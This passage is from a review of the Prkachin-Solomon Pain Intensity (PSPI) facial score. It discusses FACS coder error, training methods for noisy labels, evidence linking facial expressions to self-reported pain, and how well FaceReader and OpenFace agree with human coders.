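Valstar and colleagues report an average ICC of 0.85 for intensity grades in BP4D. If a facial score has that reliability and a pain rating has a reliability of 0.80, the observed correlation between them is the true correlation multiplied by 0.82, the square root of 0.85 × 0.80. A true correlation of 0.60 would therefore appear as about 0.49, and a perfect correlation as 0.82.

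Researchers can reverse the formula by dividing 0.49 by 0.82 to recover 0.60. This correction is accurate only if both reliabilities are. The 0.85 is for single action units, and the reliability of PSPI in patients could be quite different. Underestimating a reliability makes the corrected correlation too high.

The formula covers only random error. A bias that adds the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged, and errors common to both measures can raise it. For example, a creased forehead might mislead both the FACS coder and an observer rating the patient's pain, and their scores would agree partly because they share the same error.

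### Testing a model against imperfect labels

Random error in the test labels makes the relative difference between models look smaller. If one model has a mean squared error of 0.2 against the true intensities and another has 0.6, label noise with a variance of 0.5 raises the measured errors to 0.7 and 1.1. The better model's error is a third of the other's but appears to be almost two-thirds of it. With few test patients, the worse model could score better by chance.

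Shared bias is worse because it can give the less accurate model the better score. In the earlier example, coders mistake older patients' creases for a trace of brow lowering. A model trained on those coders' labels predicts 1, which matches the test label and gives an error of 0, while a model that correctly detects no movement predicts 0 and gets an error of 1. Testing on new patients doesn't help if the same coders, or coders with the same training, labeled them.

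*Epoch-wise label attacks for robustness against label noise* (2019) points out that medical datasets often have no clean test labels because errors run through the whole collection. The study took labels it assumed were clean and flipped a share of them in the training set only, so that the test scores stayed meaningful. Performance fell as the share increased.

No published experiment appears to have done this with action-unit grades and a pain model. In their review, Praveen and colleagues find that research on estimating intensity from weak labels has mostly dealt with coarse or missing labels, not wrong ones, which helps explain the gap.

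Pain researchers could adapt a stress test from radiology. *GreenRFM* (2026) describes the test, which used scan labels that were positive, negative or uncertain. In separate runs, the team changed 20% to 100% of the uncertain labels to negative, to positive or to a random mixture of the two, then tested each resulting model on clean labels. Changing labels in one direction simulates a biased annotator, while the random mixture simulates random error. For pain, a team could change a share of the trace-level (A) AU7 codes to zero or to B, then recompute PSPI and retrain the model.

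However, simulated mistakes may understate the damage from real coder error. *NoiseBench* (2024) compared the two in a text task where models find names in sentences. Models trained on data with simulated mistakes scored about 2.5 percentage points higher than those trained on data with real ones. Real annotators tend to err on the same difficult cases, so their mistakes form a pattern that a model can learn.

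### Which remedies address which error

Researchers have proposed many methods for training on imperfect labels, most of them designed for random error. The table shows what each method can do in principle.

| Remedy | Random error | One coder's bias | Bias shared by all coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging several coders' grades | Reduces it | Reduces it | No effect |
| Estimating each coder's bias and subtracting it | No effect | Removes it | No effect |
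| Modeling each coder separately | Estimates it | Estimates it | No effect |
| Soft labels from several coders | Records it as uncertainty | Records it as uncertainty | No effect |
| Label smoothing | May reduce its influence | No effect | No effect |
| Downweighting or correcting doubtful labels | Reduces its influence | Only with trusted labels free of it | Only with trusted labels free of it |
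| Ordinal models | Allow for it | No effect | No effect |
| Labels for rising and falling movement | Little effect | Cancels a constant bias | Cancels a constant bias |

### Using more than one coder

The most direct way to reduce coder error is to average several coders' grades. For *FEAFA+* (2021), a collection of graded facial videos, the team trained 20 coders, assigned three to each video and averaged their grades. If one coder's reliability is 0.85 and the coders' errors are independent, the reliability of a three-coder average is 3 × 0.85 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.85) = 0.94.

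Averaging coders' grades before taking the maximum inflates PSPI less than averaging their separate PSPI scores. In the earlier example of two grades truly equal to 2, averaging three coders' grades first cuts the inflation from 0.375 to about 0.23, while averaging their PSPI scores leaves it at 0.375.

With several coders, researchers can also estimate each one's bias. In *ReactionBench* (2026), eight raters gave 14,894 intensity ratings to 3,257 moments in videos of people's reactions or the events behind them. Two raters of the same moment gave the same score 57% of the time. The team estimated rater effects by fitting a model with one term for each rater and one for each moment. Subtracting these effects did not change the order of moments within any of the 250 test videos, and the correlations with software predictions stayed the same to four decimal places.

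That is reassuring about rater bias in that dataset, but ranking moments within a video is a weak test for such bias, because a rater who scores everything too high still puts the moments in the right order. PSPI users often care about the absolute score, which this bias would inflate.

Subtracting rater effects can't reveal a bias that all the raters share. If all eight raters score one point too high, the model fits equally well whether it adds that point to every rater's effect or to every moment's score, so the ratings alone can't show which is right.

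Another option is to keep every coder's grades and train the model to predict each coder separately. *Let's agree to disagree* (2019) tried this on medical-style labels with several raters per object. The per-rater predictions tracked how much the raters disagreed and indicated that one rater, and to a lesser degree a second, was inconsistent. A model trained only on the consensus could do neither. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) describes statistical models that estimate the likely true rating from several people's ordered ratings.

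All these methods need several coders to grade the same frames. In the archive, only the 1,738 frames in the reliability check have independent codes from two coders. These might be enough to estimate differences between coders but not to retrain a model.

### Soft labels and label smoothing

A soft label records the share of coders who gave each score. If two of four coders see no brow movement, one scores a trace (intensity A) and one scores intensity B, the label is 50% absent, 25% A and 25% B, and the model learns to predict those proportions. *Enhancing Ambiguous Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition with Soft Label-based Data Augmentation* (2025) cites earlier work in which soft labels from several crowd workers gave better expression recognition than single labels.

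The benefit of soft labels depends on the measure of success. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), hard labels gave the best F1, a score that combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its detections that are right. Soft labels gave probabilities that better matched the annotators' uncertainty. The study also found that intensity ratings help only if annotators use the scale consistently, and it suggests calibrating each annotator separately.

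A bedside monitor that reports its uncertainty accurately could be more useful than one with a slightly better F1. But uncertainty learned from coders reflects only the doubts they had. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) found that a model trained on the distribution of votes reproduced human disagreement well but could not distinguish an ambiguous face from an unfamiliar kind of image. A patient's oxygen mask might make the face ambiguous or the image unfamiliar.

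*Beyond the Mean* (2026) takes a similar approach to continuous emotion ratings, predicting their average and spread with a beta distribution. This distribution has fixed limits and can be skewed, which would suit PSPI near 0, where errors can only raise the score.

Some teams have only one grade per frame and create soft labels artificially. Liu, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Adversarial Synthesis of 3D Facial Action Units*, added random noise to the grades used to train two programs that generate 3D facial expressions. They measured error by grading the generated faces with separate software and comparing those grades with the ones they had requested. The average error fell slightly for one program, from 0.409 to 0.395, and rose for the other, from 0.606 to 0.643. The mixed result is unsurprising, because random noise contains no information about how a second coder would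 have graded the frames.

Label smoothing, which is simpler still, replaces a label of 1 (present) with, say, 0.95 and a label of 0 (absent) with 0.05, so that the model isn't trained to predict a label that may be wrong with complete certainty. Tallec, Dapogny and Bailly (2023), in *Fighting Noise and Imbalance in Action Unit Detection Problems*, tested it on DISFA, a set of videos of 27 people. The average F1 was 63.0 without smoothing and 62.0 with it, a difference well within the variation they report.

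Their own version smooths only the more common label, which is usually "absent." For an action unit present in 10% of frames, their chosen setting changes a 0 to about 0.11 and leaves a 1 unchanged. F1 rose to 65.8. The gain may have little to do with coder error, because the method also counteracts the shortage of positive examples, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Raising the labels of blank frames also biases the model toward detecting movement. For pain scores, this could outweigh the gain, because false traces on blank frames are already a concern.

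### Training that discounts doubtful labels

Other methods estimate which labels are wrong. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) distinguishes methods that refine the labels from methods that change the loss so that wrong labels harm the model less.

In *ReCoT*, Li, Han and colleagues (2023) trained action-unit detectors on 15,000 manually labelled face images and reached an average F1 of 65.9. When they added 50,000 images with unreliable labels and treated all the labels alike, F1 fell to 59.2. Their ReCoT method trains one network output on the manual labels and another to learn how the unreliable labels differ from them. With the same training images, it reached 70.6.

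Because ReCoT learns the difference between two sets of labels, it could in principle correct consistent bias as well as random error, but only relative to the trusted set. In this experiment, software produced the unreliable labels and people produced the trusted ones, so ReCoT would not correct any bias the human coders shared. The labels also recorded only presence, not intensity.

*LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works without a trusted set. It weights each training example according to how confident the model is and whether it agrees with the label. On pain detection, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.775 without LiLAW and 0.793 with LiLAW and added synthetic faces, so the small gain might come from either. For people with dementia there was no gain (0.787 and 0.784).

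A model's confidence in a label is a poor guide to coder bias. If coders always mistake a certain crease for brow lowering, the model quickly learns the same error and gives the wrong labels high confidence. It may give lower confidence to a correct label on a rare grimace.

### Ordinal models and cheaper labels

An ordinal model treats grades as ordered categories without assuming equal steps between them. *Deep Structured Learning for Facial Action Unit Intensity Estimation* (2017) describes a typical version. The model estimates a continuous strength for each action unit, adds an error term, and assigns a grade according to which two cutoffs the result falls between. The error is normally distributed around zero and corresponds to the random error of the measurement model. The model has no term for the coder, so if every coder assigns a B at too low an intensity, it learns a lower cutoff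 for B.

Weakly supervised models learn from less detailed labels. Ruiz, Rudovic and colleagues (2018) grouped PSPI into six levels and trained an ordinal model on the archive using only each video's peak level (*Multi-Instance Dynamic Ordinal Random Fields for Weakly-supervised Facial Behavior Analysis*). The model's frame-by-frame estimates had an ICC of 0.34 with the coders' scores. Adding labels for 10% of the frames raised this to 0.46, close to the 0.48 of an ordinal model trained with labels for every frame.

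This could save a lot of coding, but it doesn't yet reduce coder error. The team took each video's peak from the coded frames, so the labels contained both the coders' bias and the inflation that comes from choosing a maximum. Peak ratings from patients or observers, which the team suggests as an easier source of labels, would avoid bias from FACS coding but have their own errors.

Ruiz and colleagues also trained a model on DISFA using only whether an action unit was getting stronger or weaker. A coder who always grades one step high still records the same rises and falls, so this error doesn't affect the labels, but the labels also lack an absolute scale. The model's estimates correlated with the coders' grades at 0.40, almost matching the 0.41 of a fully supervised ordinal model, but its ICC was only 0.26, compared with 0.37. It could follow changes in one face but could not reliably assign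 the grades that PSPI requires.

### Doing without intensity labels

*GraphAU-Pain* (2025) cites PSPI's high sensitivity to variations in action units as a reason to sort PSPI scores into three bands: no pain (0), mild pain (1 to 4) and obvious pain (5 or more). It also reduces the action-unit labels to present or absent. An error between 2 and 3 does not change the pain band, but an error between 0 and 1 does, and coders have to judge the faintest movements at that boundary between no pain and mild pain.

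Another shortcut is to train a detector only on whether a movement is present and treat its confidence as a measure of intensity. Many detectors learn a boundary between frames with and without a movement, but nothing in the training requires a frame's distance from that boundary to match the strength of the movement. A faint smile in a clear, well-lit image could be farther from the boundary than a broad smile in shadow. *Recognition of Emotion Intensities Using Machine Learning Algorithms* raises the same objection.

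Girard (2014), in *Automatic Detection and Intensity Estimation of Spontaneous Smiles*, used two large databases to test whether distance from a presence detector's boundary can serve as a measure of smile intensity. Models trained on intensity grades estimated intensity better than these distances did, and one type was also better at detecting whether a smile was present. Girard, Cohn and De la Torre (2015), in *Estimating smile intensity*, found the same result across several methods of image analysis and concluded that researchers have to collect intensity grades. Smiles are among the easier facial movements to see, so boundary distance seems unlikely to work better for a tightened eyelid.

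*Dynamics of facial actions for assessing smile genuineness* acknowledges this result but still uses the distances, because intensity labels are hard to obtain and prone to error. The study only needed to find when each smile began, peaked and faded, and the distances were good enough for that, though they would not be good enough for PSPI.

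## Studies comparing human-coded faces with felt pain

Even if coders made no mistakes and PSPI recorded a few facial movements exactly, it could still be a poor measure of pain. Prkachin and Craig's *Expressing Pain* divides a pain episode into three stages: the person feels pain (experience), the face changes (encoding), and someone interprets the change (decoding). Coder error occurs during decoding. If the same pain makes one patient grimace and leaves another's face blank, the information is lost during encoding, and more accurate coding can't recover it.

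### The 2008 shoulder study

The original evidence for PSPI's validity comes from *The structure, reliability and validity of pain expression*, Prkachin and Solomon's study of 129 shoulder patients. The index gave similar results when patients repeated the arm tests, and it agreed with their own pain ratings.

The repeat tests are weaker evidence than they might seem. They came only 20 minutes after the first series, and people differ in how much they show on their faces, as Prkachin and Solomon point out. A patient who grimaces often will score higher both times than one who rarely does, even if neither patient's scores follow the pain closely.

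The archive's 0.74 correlation with self-report is for observer ratings, not PSPI. In *The painful face*, Ashraf, Lucey and colleagues (2009) trained software on the archive using separate labels, with observers' ratings for whole videos and scores built from facial actions for single frames. An observer watching a whole video can consider the mouth, the head and the timing of a reaction, none of which PSPI includes.

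Even a close relationship between PSPI and the observer ratings would not establish that PSPI closely tracks self-reported pain. If PSPI correlated with those ratings at 0.70, and the ratings correlated with self-report at 0.74, the correlation between PSPI and self-report could mathematically be anything from 0.04 to almost 1.

### The missing mouth

PSPI leaves out mouth opening, which Miriam Kunz's 2019 review of 37 studies listed among the reliable signs of pain. The omission could matter a great deal for shoulder patients. When Kunz and colleagues recoded the passive tests from the archive, narrowed eyes (AU6 or AU7) were the most common response, at about 121 times per 100 tests in the first series. The count exceeds 100 because some patients narrowed their eyes more than once in a test. Mouth opening came second, at 56 per 100 tests, followed by a wrinkled nose or raised lip at 40,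 and closed eyes and a lowered brow at about 33 each.

A common facial movement is useful only if it is more common in pain than at other times. *Alcohol-Induced Disinhibition of Facial Responses to Pain* (Lautenbacher, Horn-Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared painful with non-painful heat in the same 41 healthy people, in six blocks of trials. Mouth opening was more common during painful heat. The difference was 0.56 to 0.76 standard deviations, about the same as for the nose and upper lip (0.50 to 0.82).

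*Pain Cues in People With Dementia*, a scoping review, also links mouth opening to self-reported pain in some of the dementia studies it covers, and lists PSPI among the cues associated with pain. Mouth opening doesn't always indicate pain, since people open their mouths to talk and a breathing tube can hold the mouth open. But a score that ignores it will underestimate pain in patients who express it mainly that way.

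### How closely behavior follows self-report

Labus, Keefe and Jensen (2003), in *Self-reports of pain intensity and direct observations of pain behavior*, meta-analyzed 85 results from 29 studies. The studies covered pain behavior in general, including limping and guarding an injured limb as well as facial expressions. The average association between observed behavior and reported pain was z = 0.26. If z is the usual Fisher transformation of a correlation, the correlation is about 0.25, so differences in behavior account for only about 6% of the variation in reported pain.

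The association was stronger for acute pain (z = 0.35) and when patients rated their pain soon after the observation (z = 0.40, a correlation of about 0.38). The shoulder archive meets both conditions, because a movement caused the pain and patients rated it right away. The amount of observer training made no significant difference.

Coder error appears to explain little of the remaining gap. Intensity grades in BP4D have an average reliability of 0.85. If the facial scores behind the 0.38 correlation were equally reliable, perfect coding would raise the correlation only to 0.41. Coding error alone could reduce a true correlation of 0.80 to 0.38 only if reliability were about 0.23, far below the figures that FACS teams usually report. These estimates are rough because they combine a reliability from one kind of study with a correlation from another.

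*Using AI to Detect Pain through Facial Expressions* (De Sario, Haider and colleagues, 2023) reports mixed results for faces, though many studies find a significant relationship with self-report. One reason may be the participants' level of pain, since faces show little when pain is mild (*Discordant Relationship Between Evaluation of Facial Expression and Subjective Pain Rating*, 2018). The patients Kunz and colleagues studied rated their pain during passive tests at only 2.8 out of 10 on average, so many may have had pain too mild to show much on their faces.

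### Comparing people and following one person

In this invented example, three patients each do an easy, a moderate and a hard arm movement. A facial score follows each patient's pain but can't be used to rank the patients.

| Patient | Pain ratings | Peak PSPI | Average rating | Average PSPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 8 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 2 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 5, 7, 9 | 4, 6, 8 | 7 | 6 |

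The correlation between rating and PSPI is 1.00 within each patient but 0 across the three patients' averages. A nurse could use these scores to see whether patient B was improving, but not to decide whether B needed attention before A.

Across people, the correlation between facial expression and reported pain is low. *Sex differences in facial expressions of pain* (Schneider, Lautenbacher and Kunz, 2024) combined seven experiments in which 392 healthy adults received brief painful heat. People who gave higher pain ratings tended to show more on their faces, but the association was weak in men and weak to moderate in women. Among the most expressive third of participants, where a relationship should be easiest to see, the correlation was 0.25 in women and 0.02 in men.

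However, this design makes a high correlation hard to obtain. The experimenters set the heat about 3°C above each person's own pain threshold so that everyone would feel a similar amount of pain. Men's and women's average ratings fell between 7.0 and 8.2 out of 10 in every experiment. With so little real variation in pain, even a good facial measure would correlate only weakly with the ratings. Pain varies much more among patients on a ward, so the correlation there could be higher.

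The evidence from comparisons within one person looks better. In the experiment by Lautenbacher and colleagues, people narrowed their eyes more during painful than non-painful heat, by 1.13 to 1.52 standard deviations depending on the block. For the brow, the difference was 0.81 to 1.19. These effects are large, but they come from comparing heat 1°C below the pain threshold with heat 3°C above it. They show that facial movements can distinguish pain from no pain in the same person, which is easier than distinguishing a pain of 4 from a pain of 6.

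Facial coding should track felt pain more closely within a person than between people. For the same pain, one patient may report a 4 on the VAS and another a 7, and one may frown slightly while another grimaces. These differences weaken correlations between people, but they don't affect comparisons of the same patient on different days if that patient uses the scale consistently and has a stable way of expressing pain.

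### Blank faces and personal patterns

Patients' ways of expressing pain are only moderately stable. Kunz and colleagues grouped the shoulder patients by their most prominent facial movements and found four patterns, all involving narrowed eyes, plus a "stoic" group with blank faces. The last column gives the PSPI score for a simplified face showing only the movements that define each pattern, all at grade C.

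| Pattern | Patients in the first series | Patients in the second series | PSPI at grade C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed eyes alone | 39% | 42% | 3 |
| Narrowed eyes and open mouth | 25% | 13% | 3 |
| Narrowed eyes and wrinkled nose or raised lip | 18% | 24% | 6 |
| Narrowed eyes, lowered brow and closed eyes | 9% | 10% | 7 |
| No visible response | 9% | 11% | 0 |

Average pain ratings did not differ significantly between these groups, yet the simplified faces' PSPI scores range from 0 to 7. More than half of the patients were in the first two groups. If these patients showed only the movements that define their pattern, their PSPI could not exceed 5, however strong the expression.

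The team standardized each patient's scores before grouping the patients, so that the groups would reflect the kind of expression and not its strength. This gave barely visible movements more weight in patients who showed little expression. The smallest groups had only 12 to 14 patients, too few to rule out modest differences in pain between groups. Between the two series, 39% of patients changed groups, which limits how far software could rely on learning a patient's personal pattern.

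The stoic patients are the most serious problem for PSPI. Everyone in the study reported at least some pain during the tests, so these patients were in pain that their faces didn't show. In the team's earlier work with experimental heat, the share of stoic people was even higher, at 15% to 23%. If a monitoring system uses PSPI, a high score can be a reason to check on a patient, but patients with low scores still need to be checked.

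De Sario and colleagues point out that people with motor disorders such as Parkinson's disease may not make the facial movements included in PSPI, even when they are in considerable pain. A coder would correctly record little movement, but the resulting score would understate their pain.

In *Specific Behavioral Responses Rather Than Autonomic Responses Can Indicate and Quantify*, people with intellectual and developmental disabilities had stronger facial responses than a comparison group at every intensity of stimulation. In both groups, FACS scores were related to stimulus intensity and self-reported pain, while autonomic measures such as heart rate were not related to stimulus intensity. This is one of the better results for the face as a measure of pain, and it comes from a population that often struggles to report pain. But because one group responded more strongly, a cutoff chosen for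 one could be wrong for the other.

The difference between the sexes is smaller. In the combined experiments, women's facial responses were 0.40 standard deviations stronger than men's, although both sexes rated their pain the same and women received heat about 0.8°C lower. Adjusting for temperature raised the difference to 0.51.

If facial scores followed a normal distribution, a difference of 0.40 would put about 66% of women above the average man, so a patient's sex is a weak guide to their score. Women scored higher than men in all seven experiments, and Schneider and colleagues describe the difference as very stable, but its size varied from 1.72 against 1.64 to 4.00 against 1.18.

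### Pain intensity and unpleasantness

Pain has a sensory side (how strong it is) and an affective side (how unpleasant it is). Earlier studies cited by Kunz and colleagues linked narrowed eyes to the sensory side, and a lowered brow and wrinkled nose to the affective side. If that is right, up to 10 of PSPI's 16 points come from movements tied more closely to unpleasantness, and up to 5 from the movement tied to intensity.

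Two patients with equally strong pain could then get different scores because one finds it harder to bear. PSPI might also agree better with ratings of unpleasantness than with the usual ratings of intensity. Researchers could test this with the archive, since its patients rated both.

Kunz and colleagues suggest that people who have lived with pain for a long time may keep the sensory part of the expression but lose the affective part. This might explain why the largest group of shoulder patients showed only narrowed eyes, while the heat experiments found no separate group with that expression. Nobody has yet tested this by following patients over time. If the idea is correct, PSPI would tend to underrate chronic pain.

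### Changes in the face without changes in pain

Experiments that change facial expression while reported pain stays the same provide the most direct evidence that a face can be a misleading guide to pain. Lautenbacher and colleagues gave each participant a placebo, a lower dose of alcohol and a higher dose, in random order on separate days. The coders didn't know which drink a participant had taken, or whether a video was recorded before or after it.

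After the higher dose of alcohol, which brought breath alcohol to about 0.07%, facial responses to painful heat increased. Pain thresholds and ratings of intensity and unpleasantness did not change significantly. Facial responses to non-painful heat stayed the same, so the alcohol had not simply made people's faces more active. The increase was mainly in brow and upper-lip movements, both of which count toward the PSPI score.

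The team proposes that the front part of the brain normally holds back facial responses to pain, and that alcohol weakens this control. To test this, they asked participants to look away from a shape that suddenly appeared on a screen, which requires suppressing a reflex. Participants who slowed down more on this task after drinking also showed a larger increase in facial response (a correlation of 0.32). But how often they looked the wrong way showed no such relationship, so the evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best.

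Alternatively, alcohol may have impaired people's ability to rate their pain. But the faces could be right and the ratings wrong only if alcohol had increased the pain, and earlier research suggests that it slightly relieves it. The gate therefore seems the more plausible explanation. Lautenbacher and colleagues speculate that sedatives and anti-anxiety drugs could have a similar effect, which could distort scores for the many intensive-care patients who are sedated.

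In earlier work from the same laboratory, people also showed stronger facial responses to pain when their partner was present. In *The influence of communication goals and physical demands on different dimensions*, 50 people with musculoskeletal conditions lifted a series of weights. They showed more communicative pain behavior, a category that usually includes facial expressions, when researchers asked them to rate their pain than when asked to estimate the weight.

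Protective behavior depended on the task's physical demands, not on the question. It also correlated with patients' pain ratings, whereas communicative behavior did not. This complicates validation studies because asking for a pain rating may change the expression that researchers want to compare with that rating.

### Self-report can be wrong too

All of these comparisons treat the patient's rating as the standard, and ratings are easy to influence. Prkachin and Hammal describe experiments in which people rated electric shocks as less painful after watching someone tolerate them well, and as more painful after watching someone who did not. A fall from 8 to 4 after treatment also doesn't necessarily mean that the pain has halved, because the steps on the scale may not be equal.

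In studies of hypnosis, researchers suggested to hypnotized participants that they would feel little pain from cold water. Participants rated their pain, then gave a second rating as a "hidden observer," a part of the person that supposedly still felt the pain as it was. The two ratings differed, and the second seemed to reflect the true pain. But Spanos and Hewitt later found that they could shift the hidden observer's ratings by changing what participants thought the researcher expected.

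Patients may also understate their pain to seem tough. Men routinely report less pain than women, and Prkachin and Hammal note that this could reflect a real difference in sensitivity or the expectation that men should endure pain. If a patient grimaces but reports 2 out of 10, the facial expression could indicate the pain more accurately than the rating.

This defense of facial scores is fair but limited. Showing that ratings can be wrong doesn't show that the face is right, and a developer could use the argument to excuse any disagreement between the two. The same social pressure can also affect both measures. A man who hides his pain may keep his face still and give a low rating, and the two would then agree without reflecting how much pain he feels.

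To find out whether the face or the rating is wrong, researchers need something besides those two measures, such as a stimulus of known intensity or a treatment that changes one of the measures. The alcohol experiment had both a known stimulus and such a treatment, so it could identify the wrong measure better than another correlational study could.

### What a pain face means

Researchers disagree about what these expressions are, and the answer affects how anyone should read a PSPI score.

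One view is that the face carries a core signal of pain. The best evidence for it is that the same movements appear in so many groups. Prkachin and Hammal describe them in people with and without cognitive impairment, in experimental and clinical pain, and in old age. Similar movements occur in other animals. Researchers who study newborns use a separate coding system based on visible changes in the face, yet they find much the same signs: a bulging brow, squeezed eyes and a deeper fold beside the nose. Newborns have had no chance to learn how people are expected to look in pain, so culture alone can't explain the expression.

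Most of the shoulder patients in the five groups showed only part of the supposed signal, which complicates this view. Prkachin and Solomon had found in patients from the same archive that the four actions belonged together. The two results may be compatible, because if expressive people show more of all four actions, the actions will be correlated across the sample even if each person favors only one or two. Kunz and colleagues removed differences in overall expressiveness before looking for groups, so they were more likely to find personal patterns. Narrowed eyes are the best candidate for the core of the signal, because they appeared in every group except the stoic one.

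In a second view, the pain face is a social message. Pulling a hand off a stove protects the hand directly, but a grimace is useful mainly because other people see it and may help. It would then make sense for people to show more pain to a partner and less to someone who might look down on them. Schneider and colleagues suggest that boys in particular learn to hide pain, which could explain why even the most expressive men's faces were unrelated to their pain ratings.

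These two views can be reconciled, and the review *Automated Assessment of Pain* accepts both. It describes a limited set of facial actions that encode pain, and also concludes that facial expressions mainly serve to communicate. The alcohol results fit both views, because loosening people's control strengthened their facial response to painful heat but not to harmless heat. If facial expressions were only deliberate messages, it isn't obvious why weaker self-control would strengthen them. But if people regulate an underlying response, PSPI measures the pain and the regulation together, and the score alone can't separate them.

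The most skeptical position comes from research on emotion. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people express the same emotion in different ways, that similar facial movements accompany different emotions, and that research has not sufficiently accounted for context and culture. A scowl, for example, might mean anger or concentration. They concluded that facial movements do not reliably reveal a person's emotional state.

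Pain was not one of their six categories, but PSPI has the same weakness. One standard description of an angry face includes a lowered brow and tightened eyelids. Each at grade C, those two movements give a PSPI of 6, the same as the peak frames of three of the four archive videos discussed earlier. A broad smile that raises the cheeks to grade D gives a PSPI of 4. De Sario and colleagues describe a team that tested a pain classifier against PSPI scores it had calculated for DISFA, a collection of spontaneous emotional expressions not designed for studying pain.

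The full pattern of facial movements may distinguish pain better than any single movement. De Sario and colleagues cite evidence that pain expressions differ from those of basic emotions, and Kunz and Lautenbacher found that brief training on the different pain patterns helped observers distinguish pain from disgust. These findings support careful FACS coding more strongly than PSPI, which adds scores for the movements together and discards the pattern. A reader cannot tell from a PSPI score of 6 whether it came from a tightened eyelid and a wrinkled nose or from an angry scowl.

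In the studies that support PSPI, the researchers knew why the face was moving, because a physiotherapist was lifting a sore shoulder or a device was heating the skin. On a hospital ward, the same score could come from pain, nausea, anger or a bright light.

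## Tests of software against human coders

Most published accuracy figures for pain software measure how closely it matches human coders. Once coders have graded a set of videos, anyone can run a new program on them and count the disagreements. Some teams test whether a program detects individual action units, and others test whether it reproduces the whole PSPI score.

### Detecting single action units

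Recall is the share of the coders' action units that the software finds, and precision is the share of the software's detections that the coders confirm. F1 combines the two into a single score.

*Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* describes a 2022 test of FaceReader 7, a commercial program, on 400 five-second clips of 40 healthy adults feeling painful heat on the leg. The conditions favored the software. The researchers chose the 40 from a group of 126, excluding people with poor video, people with glasses or hair over the face, and 44 people whose faces did not respond reliably to the heat. They scored only whether the program identified the action units that appeared anywhere in a clip, not whether it got their intensity or exact timing right.

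Even so, its average recall over 20 action units was 0.36, its precision 0.43 and its F1 0.32. Its highest F1 was 0.65, for brow lowering (AU4). F1 was 0.40 for eyelid tightening (AU7), one of the most common movements in the clips.

F1 has the same formula as the Ekman-Friesen index, so these results can be set beside the human coders' agreement with each other, which was 0.87. The comparison is a little unfair, because the average of 0.32 gives rare movements as much weight as common ones. Pooling all the movements gives the program somewhere between 0.36 and 0.47. (The range is wide because the printed figures don't quite fit together. For AU4, the recall implies about 248 correct detections and the precision about 201, though the two numbers should be the same.)

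*The Delaware Pain Database* (Mende-Siedlecki, Qu-Lee et al., 2020) tested OpenFace, a free program, on 100 photographs of young adults posing expressions, half of which viewers had classed as pain. The program's agreement with one trained FACS coder (kappa) was 0.45 for brow lowering (AU4) but 0.06, barely better than chance, for upper-lip raising (AU10).

| Movement in PSPI | FaceReader 7 recall | FaceReader 7 precision | OpenFace recall | OpenFace precision |
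|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brow lowering (AU4) | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Cheek raising (AU6) | 0.15 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Eyelid tightening (AU7) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Nose wrinkling (AU9) | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Upper-lip raising (AU10) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Eye closure | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

(OpenFace has no detector for eye closure, AU43, so its figures are for blinking, AU45.)

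The table can't be used to rank the two programs, because posed photographs are easier to code than brief reactions to heat. But it shows that the programs tend to make opposite errors. FaceReader missed most of the cheek, eyelid, nose and lip movements. OpenFace found most of them but also reported many that the coder did not see. It detected a raised lip in 86% of the pain expressions, while the coder marked a raised lip in 34%.

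Missed and falsely detected action units both change the PSPI. A frame coded 4B + 7C + 10B should score 7, but a program that detects only the lowered brow gives it 2. A program that detects raised lips where there are none scores those faces too high. An alarm triggered by the PSPI would therefore need a different cutoff for each program.

Precision and recall make OpenFace look better at detecting AU7 than it was, because the coder marked AU7 in 77 of the 100 photographs. A program that reported AU7 in every photograph would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.77. OpenFace's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.36. It did best on parted lips (kappa 0.90), which PSPI does not include.

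Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues judged OpenFace reliable enough to code five pain-related facial movements. For each photograph, they counted how many of the five were present and compared the count with how much pain viewers saw in the face. The correlation was 0.75 when the count used the human coder's codes and 0.58 when it used OpenFace's, so the software lost a good part of the information.

### Wrinkles and the resting face

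FaceReader 7's precision was lower for participants aged 40 to 65 than for those aged 20 to 39, though recall and F1 did not differ significantly. The older group's average age was only 52, so the test doesn't show how well the program would code an 85-year-old's face. The same paper cites a 2019 study of older adults with dementia by Babak Taati's group in Toronto, in which OpenFace and another program, Affdex, also had poor agreement with human coders, about 0.3 to 0.4.

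FaceReader 9.1, a later version, sometimes failed at the more basic step of finding a face. In *SynPain*, Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make 10,710 portraits of 5,355 invented people, each shown once with a neutral face and once with an expression. FaceReader found no face in 12.4% of the pain portraits and 1.2% of the neutral ones. It failed on 6.8% of faces aged 75 to 93 and 1.2% of those aged 20 to 35. For pain expressions, the failure rate was 29.9% on Black faces and 3.6% on White faces. A monitor with this fault would lose data mainly when the patient was in pain, so the average pain estimate from the remaining frames would be too low.

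When FaceReader found a face, the average PSPI was 6.7 for pain expressions and 2.9 for neutral faces, which should score close to 0. A false reading of 2.9 at rest would hide many faint expressions in the UNBC-McMaster archive. Some of the 2.9 could come from the image generator, which may have produced faces that were not fully relaxed.

A detector can easily misclassify a permanent crease as a movement. Feng and de Sa (2024), in *One-Frame Calibration with Siamese Network in Facial Action Unit Recognition*, point out that the FACS manual repeatedly instructs human coders to take the person's neutral face into account, while most software analyzes each image alone. Their program takes two images of the same person, one neutral and one to be graded. It processes both in the same way, subtracts one intermediate result from the other, and estimates intensity from the difference.

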